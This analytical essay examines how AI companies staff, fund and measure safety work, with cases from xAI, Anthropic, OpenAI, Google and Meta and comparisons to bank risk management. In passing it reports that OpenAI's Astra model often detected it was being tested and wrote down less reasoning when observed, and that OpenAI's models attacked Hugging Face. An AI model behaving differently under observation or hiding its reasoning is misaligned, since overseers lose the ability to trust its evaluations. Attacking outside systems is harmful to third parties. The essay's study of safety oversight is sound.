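The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, had only two or three people on its safety team for most of 2025. The team may have been too small for the pattern of underfunding a safety team and then retiring it to begin.

By January 2026, users of Musk's social network X were getting Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature. CNN reported that three people who worked on safety had left the company in the preceding weeks, including the head of product safety.

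In February, two former xAI employees spoke anonymously to The Verge. One called safety "a dead org" at the company. The other said that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he saw safety measures as a kind of censorship. Their accounts aren't strong evidence about Musk's motives, but they do fit the size of the safety team and what Grok was doing.

Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job at the company, and that he didn't want a powerless department that existed to reassure outsiders. He pointed to the safety of Tesla's cars and SpaceX's rockets. Meyer and Rowan would recognise that kind of department, and a team of two or three people may have had little power. But NASA checks the SpaceX rockets that carry its astronauts, and government agencies can order Tesla to recall a car. Grok had no comparable outside check before a release. If safety really was everyone's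 job at xAI, somebody should have been able to stop the image tool before regulators got involved.

The reports support the pattern's first two claims, a continuing need and too few resources. Their support for the third is weaker, because a team of 30 might have found more problems with Grok and still lost the argument to Musk. On the fourth, neither former employee said that xAI had dropped its safety team for poor performance.

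### Anthropic

Anthropic has mostly added safety teams. Jan Leike joined in May 2024, shortly after resigning from OpenAI, and started a team to continue the kind of research done by Superalignment, which OpenAI had closed. Some of his former colleagues followed him. In 2025 Anthropic also set up a safeguards research team under Mrinank Sharma.

New teams are only weak evidence that safety gets enough resources. Anthropic grew from a few hundred employees in 2023 to several thousand in 2026, so its safety teams could have gained many people and still become a smaller share of the company.

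Sharma resigned in February 2026 with a public letter saying that "the world is in peril" from AI and other crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both in himself and within the organisation, which faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He didn't say that Anthropic had refused him staff or compute. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards.

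Sharma's letter is a serious criticism from someone who knew Anthropic well. It concerns priorities and pressure, so it resembles David Robinson's later complaint about OpenAI more than Leike's. A resignation is also a much smaller event than the retirement of a team, and there is no known report that Anthropic closed the team when Sharma left.

In March 2026 Anthropic moved its Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, into a new Anthropic Institute along with its economists and its researchers on AI's social effects. The institute was set up to study how powerful AI will affect society and to inform the public about it. Google also moved people who test for catastrophic risks into a unit with a public role later that year, but its team joined a division that lobbies, while Anthropic's institute is a research body under one of the company's founders.

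In August 2026 Anthropic moved engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some of this is clearly safety work, such as preventing the theft of a model or stopping one from reaching systems it shouldn't, but keeping the service running for customers mostly isn't. The move adds to Anthropic's safety effort only to the extent that it shifted engineers from product work to safety work.

### How the cases compare

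| Case | Staff before and after | Rival explanation that fits on its face | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society, 2022–23 | About 30, then 7, then none | The work moved; company-wide cuts for the last seven | The remaining staff said they were too few for their plans |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics, 2022 | All but one lost their jobs | Company-wide cuts | Trust and safety at first lost only about 15 per cent |
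| Meta, Responsible Innovation, 2022 | About two dozen, then none | The work moved | No guarantee of new jobs |
| Meta, Responsible AI, 2023 | Shrunk, then split up | The work moved, after company-wide cuts | The team was already "a shell" |
| Meta, risk review, 2025 | More than 100 jobs cut | The work moved, to software | The plans reportedly reached into sensitive areas |
| Google, Ethical AI, 2020–21 | Both heads gone; a plan for 200 researchers | The leaders left | Google removed at least one of them, and kept the team |
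| Google, Responsible Innovation, 2022–24 | Moved, then split up | The work moved; the leader left | Staff feared a shift towards protecting Google |
| Google DeepMind, responsibility, 2026 | About 90 before, and the same promised after | The work moved, with the team intact | Google had argued in 2024 for being close to the models |
| xAI, safety, 2025–26 | Two or three for most of 2025; three departures reported by January 2026 | Management changed its view of the problem | Musk may have held the same view from the start |
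| Anthropic, safeguards research, 2026 | Head resigned | The leader left | No known retirement to explain |

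## What counts as safety work, and how is a safety team's performance judged?

Microsoft decided for itself whom to include when it counted 400 responsible AI staff at the end of 2023. Any company that reports on its safety effort has to make a similar choice, which can determine whether the effort seems to have grown or shrunk. Suppose a company closes a team that studies how to control future AI systems and hires the same number of people to train its current model to follow instructions. The company has kept its safety staff the same size if that training counts as safety work, but has replaced safety work with product development if it counts as capability research.

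### Why the same training can be both

A language model that has only learned to predict text is a poor assistant. It may answer a question with a list of further questions, because such lists are common on the internet. Developers fix this in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text. They typically show the model examples of good answers, ask people to choose the better of two of its answers, and adjust it towards the kind people prefer. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, post-training can improve a model's reasoning or prevent it from responding to requests in malicious ways.

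Training a model to follow instructions is alignment work, if alignment means making AI programs share their users' goals. It also has safety value, since a company that tells a model to stay out of a customer's database needs it to obey. But a model that follows instructions is also a better product and can help more in building the next model. The same training can add to the danger, because an obedient model is more useful to a fraudster. Developers therefore also train models to refuse some requests, which is much easier to classify as safety work.

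Motives don't help much in deciding what counts as safety work, because a safety researcher who wants a controllable model and a product manager who wants a popular one could both approve the same training run.

The label can also affect a team's record. If a safety team develops a method that improves the product, a product group may well take it over and report later gains as its own. The safety team is left with the work that has the least visible benefit. An executive comparing the two groups then credits the product group with improving the product and sees the safety team mostly as an expense.

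### Where to draw the line

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things the public should be able to track at AI companies, including how they divide their compute. According to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Anthropic chose compute because it shows where developers concentrate their efforts and is among the easiest inputs to verify. Anthropic put safety's share of its research compute at 6 per cent, and Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) among the work included in that figure.

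Training a model to follow instructions can serve both safety and capability, so a company that defines safety work by a list of subjects also needs a rule for mixed work. It could classify each project by its main aim and count projects that serve both aims equally as capability research. This would stop the company from counting evenly split projects as safety work to look more careful, but somebody would still have to judge which aim is the main one.

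Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a stricter rule as part of a plan to slow AI development by moving compute away from capability research. They count any compute that makes models more capable as capability compute, even if the work also helps safety. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. Their own wording creates one, because they also define non-capability research as research with "minimal" side effects on capability. A project that makes models very slightly more capable could count as either kind of research.

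An invented safety team that uses 100 units of compute shows how much the rule matters.

| Work | Compute | By the team's own label | Ties count as capability | Any gain in capability counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions, which serves both aims equally | 50 | Safety | Capability | Capability |
| A way to find errors in a model's reasoning, mainly for safety | 15 | Safety | Safety | Capability |
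| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | 20 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon | 15 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| **Total for safety** | **100** | **100** | **50** | **35** |

The team does the same work in every column. If the team doubled its refusal training and weapons testing the next year, and the company switched from the team's own labels to Dean and Larsen's rule, the reported total would fall from 100 to 70.

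In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the compute that companies spend on making models more capable, and they expect companies to relabel work to get around the limit. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would be simple and hard to evade, but they reject this partly because they think companies should be free to spend the remaining compute on safety. In doubtful cases, they would still rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They care little about how work that needs hardly any compute is classified.

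Both preferences make sense for slowing AI down, but they make it harder to tell whether a safety team is underfunded. Counting doubtful work as capability research makes the safety effort look smaller than it is. Ignoring work that needs little compute may leave out much safety research, which usually needs less compute than training large frontier models, as Anthropic noted in the announcement that Infobae covered. A strict rule designed for pacing will therefore probably exaggerate underfunding.

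A company's safety share of compute also depends on the total used. In Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure, a hypothetical company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research, 4 per cent for other research, and 4 per cent for classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse. Someone could put its safety share at 4 per cent of all compute, 8 per cent with the classifiers included, or about 6 per cent of research compute. Even the 4 per cent may be too high, because research that doesn't make models more capable isn't necessarily about safety. Westover and Sheffield, for example, would class some narrow product development as non-capability research.

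Dean and Larsen worry that companies will misclassify capability research once they have to publish the figures, perhaps without meaning to deceive. They want an outside auditor to check each disclosure and the company to describe perhaps 30 of its non-capability projects, picked at random in proportion to the compute they use. This should catch a large capability project filed under the wrong heading, but it would reveal much less about small safety projects. A project with 1 per cent of the non-capability compute would have about a 26 per cent chance of appearing among the 30, and one with 0.1 per cent about a 3 per cent chance. Safety work filed as capability research wouldn't appear at all.

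### Safety scores that rise with ability

A safety team can also get credit for progress that would have happened without it. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on standard safety tests, or benchmarks, with the models' general capability. Scores on many of these benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability and with the amount of compute used in training. A company could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one, which is the practice the paper's title refers to.

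Suppose someone ranks five models by general ability and again by their scores on a safety test, and the two rankings differ only because two neighbouring models swap places. The rank correlation is then 0.9, which is strong on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Anyone who knew the ability ranking could have predicted nearly the whole safety ranking without running the test.

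This matters when a company judges a team by such a test. Say the company's old model scored 60, its new one scores 75, and the safety team claims credit for the 15-point gain. If other models as capable as the new one typically score 72 without special safety work, the team probably contributed closer to 3 points, and the other 12 came from building a more capable model. A cleaner test would compare two copies of the same model, one with the team's method and one without.

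A safety improvement can be real even if it correlates with general ability. If more capable models make fewer mistakes about drug doses, patients are safer, regardless of who deserves the credit. A weak correlation doesn't prove that a test measures safety, since scores assigned by coin toss would also be unrelated to ability. Greater ability can also create hazards that a benchmark doesn't cover, so a company's safety scores and the danger from its models can rise together.

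*Safetywashing* recommends defining safety research as a set of goals that researchers can separate by measurement from general advances in capability. Dean and Larsen's rule is similar. Both would help stop companies from passing off ordinary progress as safety work. But a team judged only on separable goals has a reason to avoid methods that also make models more useful, which are the methods companies are most likely to adopt.

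Besides correlating with ability, a good safety score may now show only that a model behaves well under observation. According to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript from the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, researchers who tested OpenAI's Astra model found that about half the time it could tell it was in a test. The model also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. By this account, OpenAI used its pause in training for more safety tests, but released Astra even though the testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

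### Four measures of a team, and how they mislead

For an alignment team, papers are the easiest output to count. A team under pressure to produce them will tend to choose short projects that are likely to succeed. A company can also reduce the count by restricting what its staff publish, and such restrictions were one of Miles Brundage's reasons for leaving OpenAI. Other kinds of safety team may have good reasons to publish little. For example, a detailed paper on how to get biological weapons advice out of an unreleased model could do more harm than good.

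The number of hazards found is a better measure for a team that tests models, but it depends on both how many hazards exist and what fraction of them the team finds. A team that reported ten serious problems last year and two this year may have had a safer model to test, or it may have lost the people and compute it needed to find the other eight. An underfunded team's report may therefore look much like that of a team that is no longer needed. A simple count also gives a rude joke the same weight as instructions for making a nerve agent, so a team can raise its total by looking for problems that are easy to find.

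The Astra testers' work shows another weakness of judging a team by the number of hazards it finds. Their most useful finding was apparently that their own tests couldn't settle whether the model was safe. That finding wouldn't add to the count, but an executive deciding whether to launch needs to know when a reassuring result is unreliable.

The number of launches changed or delayed is a better measure of what a company wants from a safety team, because a warning protects people only if the company acts on it. But a team without the power to delay a launch has no delays of its own to count. OpenAI's preparedness team, for example, could only supply evidence. A year without a delay could mean that the team found nothing or that leadership overruled good advice.

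Microsoft's Ethics and Society team tested Bing Image Creator and warned the company about it. If the team were judged by the number of launches it changed, it would get credit for this work only if Microsoft really modified the tool in response, even though the testing was equally good either way.

A strong team may also delay few launches, because product managers who know it will stop an unsafe launch have good reason to fix the model before asking for approval. Conversely, a team could increase its count of delays by objecting to harmless features. A fairer record would list each recommendation, the evidence for it, and what management decided and why. Reviewers could then judge the quality of the advice separately from whether management followed it.

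Incidents get the most attention from executives and journalists, and a serious one can ruin a team's reputation in a day. But an incident counts against the team only if it had a reasonable chance to find the hazard and missed it, or found it and thought it minor. Management is responsible if it accepted a risk the team had reported, and a lack of resources may be to blame if the team got the model two days before launch. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a fair review of the preparedness team would have covered what the team had predicted and what its superiors had done about it.

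Incident counts also have to be adjusted for the number of people using a product. If a company has 10 incidents with 50 million users and then 15 with 150 million, the count has risen by half but the rate per user has halved. A run without incidents is also weak evidence of safety. NASA, for example, flew 24 shuttle missions before it lost Challenger. If each release had a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious incident, a company would still have a 59 per cent chance of getting through five releases without one.

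Capability researchers can often show within days whether a new training method raises a model's scores, so executives who review both kinds of work may think the safety team is less productive.

### What responsible AI staff report

Researchers have interviewed people who do this work, most of them in responsible AI and ethics jobs. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on 25 interviews with ethics workers at technology companies and on observations at industry workshops and training programmes. The companies rewarded staff for metrics tied to revenue from frequent product launches, while the results of ethics work were hard to prove or quantify. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that staff will neglect ethics work under those conditions.

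The same study found decoupling of the kind that Meyer and Rowan described. Because the companies didn't change their structures, ethics workers tried to change the organisation themselves through persuasion and diplomacy, so their results depended partly on how receptive the product managers were. Two equally able people could end the year with very different records if only one had worked with a sympathetic manager.

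Reorganisations probably hurt people who work by persuasion more than most. An engineer who moves to a new group can still write code, but they have to find out again who makes the decisions and earn those people's trust. A company that measures their results soon after a reorganisation may mistake the effects of the move for poor performance.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, had earlier interviewed practitioners about which organisational structures helped or hindered their work, which they would prefer, and how a company could move towards those. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the paper's four co-authors, was then at Accenture and by the following year was running Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. The study treats a company's culture and structure as influencing how effective responsible AI work can be. If that is right, a team's disappointing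 record is partly evidence about the company, and a new team in the same position may do no better.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) separates success in changing a company's practices from success in changing its products. Ethics staff may persuade a company to adopt a lasting practice, such as a new tool or review process, that may not affect its products. Microsoft's count of product reviews, for example, is good evidence of an established process but much weaker evidence of safer products.

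Staff accounts are biased because people whose work has disappointed them have a reason to blame the structure around them. A manager might say of the same episode that they failed to make a convincing case. Twenty-five interviews can also show how a problem arises, but not how common it is. The findings may not fully apply to teams that test for dangerous capabilities, because those teams work towards a definite result, whether a model has crossed a threshold, while an ethics adviser may be able to point only to a conversation with a designer.

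## How much do the companies spend on safety?

Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock-market listing had 261 pages of main text but no figure for its spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on its safety investments were unclear.

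The other large AI companies don't seem to publish a safety budget either. The public evidence is one week of compute figures from Anthropic, a data firm's estimate of staff numbers, the reported cost of OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge.

### Anthropic's 6 per cent

Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute for safety work between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Anthropic called this figure conservative because, when work served safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

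Anthropic also gave a figure of 12 per cent, and journalists disagree about what it measures. Reuters reported that 12 per cent of the compute for research carried out by AI went to safety (Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research made up 12 per cent of all research compute. Bloomberg merged the two figures and wrote that 6 to 12 per cent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring" (Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

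Reuters is very probably right. Infobae, The Indian Express, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and the Israeli newspaper Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* all give the same reading, as does EconoTimes, which published its version more than five weeks later. But all five drew on one Anthropic post, so their agreement is evidence of what Anthropic wrote, not an independent check of the number. Bloomberg's word "monitoring" looks too narrow, since the work included alignment, interpretability and evaluation.

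If Reuters is right, AI-driven work used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute, because otherwise safety's overall share would have been above 6 per cent. If it used a fifth, safety got 12 per cent of that fifth and 4.5 per cent of the rest. One possible reason for the gap is that the largest training runs use enormous amounts of compute and may not count as AI-driven.

The 6 per cent also leaves out the compute that serves customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went on something other than serving paying customers. If about 73 per cent was research and development, safety got roughly 4 per cent of the total. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s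 IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Safety's share of that would be about $390 million, excluding salaries. This is a very rough estimate, because it treats one week in July as typical of the preceding six months.

A single week's figures can easily be misleading. If a company uses 60 of its 1,000 units of research compute for safety and then starts a training run that takes another 500 units, safety's share drops from 6 to 4 per cent even though the safety work hasn't changed.

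Measuring safety work by compute can also understate the effort, because safety research may need fewer chips than frontier training. Business Today adds that some of it depends more on human expertise. For example, a researcher might spend a month of paid time reading a model's reasoning for signs of deception while using very few chips.

### Counting staff from outside

In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist tried to count the companies' safety staff. The companies had declined to give figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to the column, which Mint republished. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees between them, so safety staff made up at most 3.4 per cent. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

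Glass.ai got these numbers by web scraping, using software to search public LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other sources for signs that someone did safety-related work. It defined such work broadly, to include security and protecting users' mental health. It also considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and people in bug bounty schemes, through which companies pay for reports of flaws.

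Glass.ai will have missed people whose profiles don't mention safety, and may have counted some bug hunters who aren't employees. The missed employees are probably the larger error, because embedded safety work is hard to recognise from a job title.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said that the estimates were too low. Anthropic said that its key teams all include safety work and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many people reduce AI risks as their day job. This is a reasonable objection to a count based on LinkedIn. But all three companies again declined to provide their own numbers, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the safety staff Glass.ai missed. If it missed half, the true number would be 746, or nearly 7 per cent of 11,000.

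Even an exact count wouldn't show whether there were enough people. According to the column, a core team of about a dozen, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the DeepMind protein-folding research that led to a Nobel Prize.

### What OpenAI's monitoring costs

In August 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, the system adds about 20 per cent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI says it won't bill customers for it.

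This 20 per cent is an operating cost, unlike the 20 per cent that OpenAI promised in 2023. Monitoring checks what today's models are doing, whereas Superalignment's job was to work out how to control much more capable ones. A company could spend heavily on monitoring while employing no alignment researchers.

The percentage also applies only to the work the system covers. If that work uses 10 per cent of OpenAI's compute, monitoring uses the equivalent of another 2 per cent. The compute used for monitoring also depends on how much risky work the company does. Doubling the risky training would double it, and pausing the training would reduce it to zero, even though the pause would probably make everyone safer.

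Still, this is spending on safety, and it may be harder to cut than a research team's computing budget. A manager can borrow a research team's chips for a quarter with no visible harm. If OpenAI's rule is that risky work can't run without the monitor, a manager would have to break that rule openly to take the monitor's chips.

Anthropic has a similar expense, a monitor that screens every action by its research agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. Infobae doesn't list it among the work within the 6 per cent, so Anthropic may have counted the monitor's compute separately.

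### What a pledge of 20 per cent is worth later

OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, but people often leave out the date. The Bloomberg column, for example, describes a promise to use 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power on safety research. That would soon become a far larger commitment, because it would grow as OpenAI acquired more compute.

Suppose a company sets aside a fixed amount of compute for safety, equal to 20 per cent of its current total. If its total compute then triples every year, the safety share falls to 6.7 per cent after one year, 2.2 per cent after two and 0.7 per cent after three.

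OpenAI's compute has grown faster than this. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that computing power has grown about fourfold a year. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the computing power of all of a company's chips.

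| End of year | OpenAI's total compute | 20% of the 2023 amount, as a share of the total | 20% of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 100,000 | 20,000, or 20% | 20,000 |
| 2024 | About 400,000 | 20,000, or 5% | 80,000 |
| 2025 | About 1.7 million | 20,000, or 1.2% | 340,000 |

By the end of 2025, the broad reading of the pledge would therefore have required 17 times as many chips as the narrow one. Epoch AI expects roughly another fourfold increase in 2026, which would reduce the fixed amount's share to about 0.3 per cent.

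The starting point of 100,000 is uncertain. OpenAI probably had fewer chips running in July 2023 than in December, but it may have "secured" others it had ordered but not yet received. Epoch AI also describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual data.

Even on the narrow reading, this was a serious promise. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when it had an average of about a million H100 equivalents. At that rate, 20,000 of them would cost about $300 million a year. OpenAI's reported refusals of the team's requests for compute are therefore troubling on either reading.

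### Amount, share and adequacy

A safety budget can grow quickly while its share of the total falls. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Safety's share could have fallen by almost three-quarters over that year without any fall in the dollars. If the share had gone from 10 per cent to 5, spending on safety compute would still have nearly doubled, from $233 million to about $448 million. Anthropic could then truthfully have said that it was spending more on safety than ever, and a critic could truthfully have replied that safety's share had halved. (Both percentages are invented, as there is no known figure for 2025.)

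Neither person would have shown whether the money was enough, because that requires an estimate of what the task needs. A team might need 50 units of compute to test a year's models properly and get 60. The next year it might get 160 but need 200, because there are more models and each is harder to test. Its compute would have grown by 167 per cent, but it would have gone from having a fifth more than it needed to having a fifth less. If the tests had needed only 150 units, 160 would have been enough.

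The task seems to be growing at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check.

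If faster development means twice as many models to test, a team with a fixed amount of compute has half as much for each one. But Anthropic's compute spending nearly quadrupled, so a team with a fixed share of it could have tested twice as many models and spent almost twice as much on each. More capable models may need much longer tests, though, and nobody has published an estimate of how much longer.

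Gan notes that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 per cent is far below this, although that figure covers compute and not salaries. A third is also a round number that people can campaign for. It may be a good policy, but a company that falls short of it may still give its safety team enough to do its job.

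### When AI systems do the safety research

Staff numbers become a less reliable guide to safety spending as companies hand more research to AI. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which nine Claude agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on an open-ended safety research problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents worked for a total of 800 hours, used about $18,000 of compute, and closed 97 per cent of the performance gap that the task measured. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week.

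The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. Two people working 40 hours each put in 80 hours, and the agents had ten times that. The problem also had a score the agents could keep trying to raise, which many safety questions don't have. But at $22.50 an hour, even a rather inefficient agent may be worth running.

A safety team of ten with many agents could therefore get through more experiments than a team of 20 without them. If a company cuts a team from 20 people to ten, the head count can't show whether the team has become more efficient or can no longer do its work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is nearly six agents for each employee, and a staff count leaves out the agents. Agents use compute,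 so the compute share should become more informative as automation spreads.

Automation can also increase the amount of safety work needed, because capability researchers use the same agents. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not reveal whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research. They propose tracking, among other things, how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as chips, instead of wages. Safety received 12 per cent of Anthropic's compute for AI-driven research, twice its overall share, but this doesn't show that safety benefits more from automation, because the other 88 per cent went to other work.

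Some safety work still needs people, and more agents can create more of it. Anthropic's monitoring passes about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. Ten times as many agents behaving the same way would produce about 500. If an executive cuts safety staff because agents can run the experiments, the remaining staff may not have time to review these cases.

### Where more compute could come from

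Extra compute for safety has to come from some other use. Most arguments about this weigh safety against capability research, but Gan, an economist, points out that a company could also take some of the compute it uses to serve customers, and built a model to compare the two options.

In the model, a company starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety and 45 per cent serving customers. The model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. Gan assumes that at full speed this period carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. That figure is a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also runs the model with 25 per cent.

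Safety research builds up knowledge, which lowers the danger from then on. If s is the percentage of compute that goes to safety, the speed of learning compared with the starting point is

y = ½ + ½√(s/5)

The first half stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company finds out by studying models it has already released. The square root means extra compute has diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 per cent makes learning only about 21 per cent faster.

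Taking compute from customers immediately worsens their service but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research slows the whole schedule. This gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level. Customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up when the period ends.

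Gan finds that the cheaper source of extra safety compute depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use. If customers would end up with more than 63.5 per cent of the company's compute, it is cheaper to take the safety compute from them. Below that share, capability research should contribute too. Customers' share would rise to 95 per cent, above the threshold, if they could use all the freed compute, but would stay at 45 per cent, below it, if they could use none.

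The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64 per cent of the compute. Capability research is then the cheaper source, however much compute customers could use. Gan thinks Anthropic may be in that position because at least 73 per cent of its spending doesn't serve paying customers. This holds only if most of that spending is capability research, and some of it presumably pays for free users and internal tools.

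In the model, suppose customers give up 11.5 per cent of the service they would have had during the 18 months. If the extra compute is spread evenly over that period, safety's share rises from 5 to nearly 15 per cent. If the company instead uses more of it early, when the knowledge gained can protect against more of the later danger, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent in the milder version.

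Much of that benefit comes from Gan's assumption that safety research is productive enough for a 12-month pause at the start to cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. If alignment is much harder than that, the same compute would bring a smaller benefit. The model also has only one company, a fixed deadline instead of rivals who react, and a regulator who can see how the company uses its chips and enforce the split. No such regulator exists, so the percentages are a poor guide to what any real company would achieve.

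The comparison between the two sources is more useful than the percentages. In Gan's model, a company could give its safety team more chips by taking them from customers, which would lose it some revenue but wouldn't delay any new capability. This matters because a company may say that it can't give the team more chips without falling behind its competitors.

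## Does moving safety work into other teams preserve it?

When companies retire a safety team, they usually say the work will continue elsewhere, as OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all have. This can be true, because an engineer on a product team can test a model for dangerous advice just as well as anyone on a central team if they have enough time, the right skills and a manager who wants to know the results.

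### Closer to the models

The best argument for embedded safety work is that it can start earlier. Suppose a company's planned training data includes documents that would teach its model to write malicious code. A safety researcher who works with the training team can remove them before training starts. A central team that doesn't see the model until it is finished would find the problem months later, when fixing it means delaying the launch or adding a filter. Embedded staff also hear things that nobody writes down, such as which tests the engineers rushed.

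Product managers may also find it easier to ignore a central team than a colleague. The Next Web notes that many security organisations have moved risk analysis into engineering for this reason.

A central office may make everyone else less careful. Around 2000, many banks appointed chief risk officers, executives who oversee risk across the firm. In an article from the University of Toronto, the sociologist Kim Pernell suggests that the appointments led other managers to believe somebody else was handling risk, so they had less reason to police themselves. Dobbin (2017) reports in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives rose sharply after the appointments.

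Dobbin's second explanation is that the risk officers themselves favoured derivatives because they wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk. This is much less helpful to the case for embedding, because it suggests that risk experts can adopt the aims of the business, and people who work inside a product team all day are probably more likely to do so.

### Nobody sees the whole risk

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) quotes Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, on the financial crisis of 2007–08. He said that before the crisis, senior managers at some banks knew about the subprime mortgages on the bank's own books but didn't realise that the bank could also lose money on subprime through separate vehicles it had set up, firms that owed it money, and complex securities.

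An AI company that splits its safety work by subject could accept more total risk than anyone has approved. If four teams each test a new model for one type of harm, and each accepts a 3 per cent chance of a serious incident, the chance of at least one incident is about 11 per cent, assuming the risks are independent. Some hazards may also not be assigned to any team. Schuett (2022) points out in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that two teams can each wrongly assume that the other is dealing with a risk.

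The other objection is that embedded staff answer to managers with launch dates. A tester who wants another week of tests has to ask one of these managers for it, and even an honest tester may then interpret unclear results in the model's favor a little more often.

### Three lines of defence

Banks usually have both embedded and separate risk staff. Under the three lines of defence model, the business units that sell products or make trades also manage the risks they create. A separate risk function gives them expert help, but also monitors and challenges them. Internal audit then checks the work of both and reports to the board, independently of management. The European code for AI companies similarly distinguishes the executives who own a risk from the one who monitors them.

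On this model, a company that moves its central safety team into product teams strengthens its first line of defence but weakens its second, because the people who used to challenge the product managers now work for them. Day-to-day safety work may well improve, but the company loses a check on those managers unless it gives somebody else the job of challenging them.

The model became much more popular after the 2007–08 crisis. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 per cent said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He also reports criticisms that the risk function may be too close to the people making profits, may lack the skills to challenge them, and may see only what they choose to show it. Another criticism is that having three lines can create a false sense of security, because each group expects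 another to catch its mistakes.

### Evidence from banks

Ellul and Yerramilli tested whether banks with stronger risk management took less risk. They scored each bank every year from 1994 to 2009 on six items:

- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how that person's pay, excluding shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
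- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

They combined the six into one index, weighting them statistically by how they vary together. The sample was the 72 publicly listed companies among the 100 largest US bank holding companies, which together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets in 2007.

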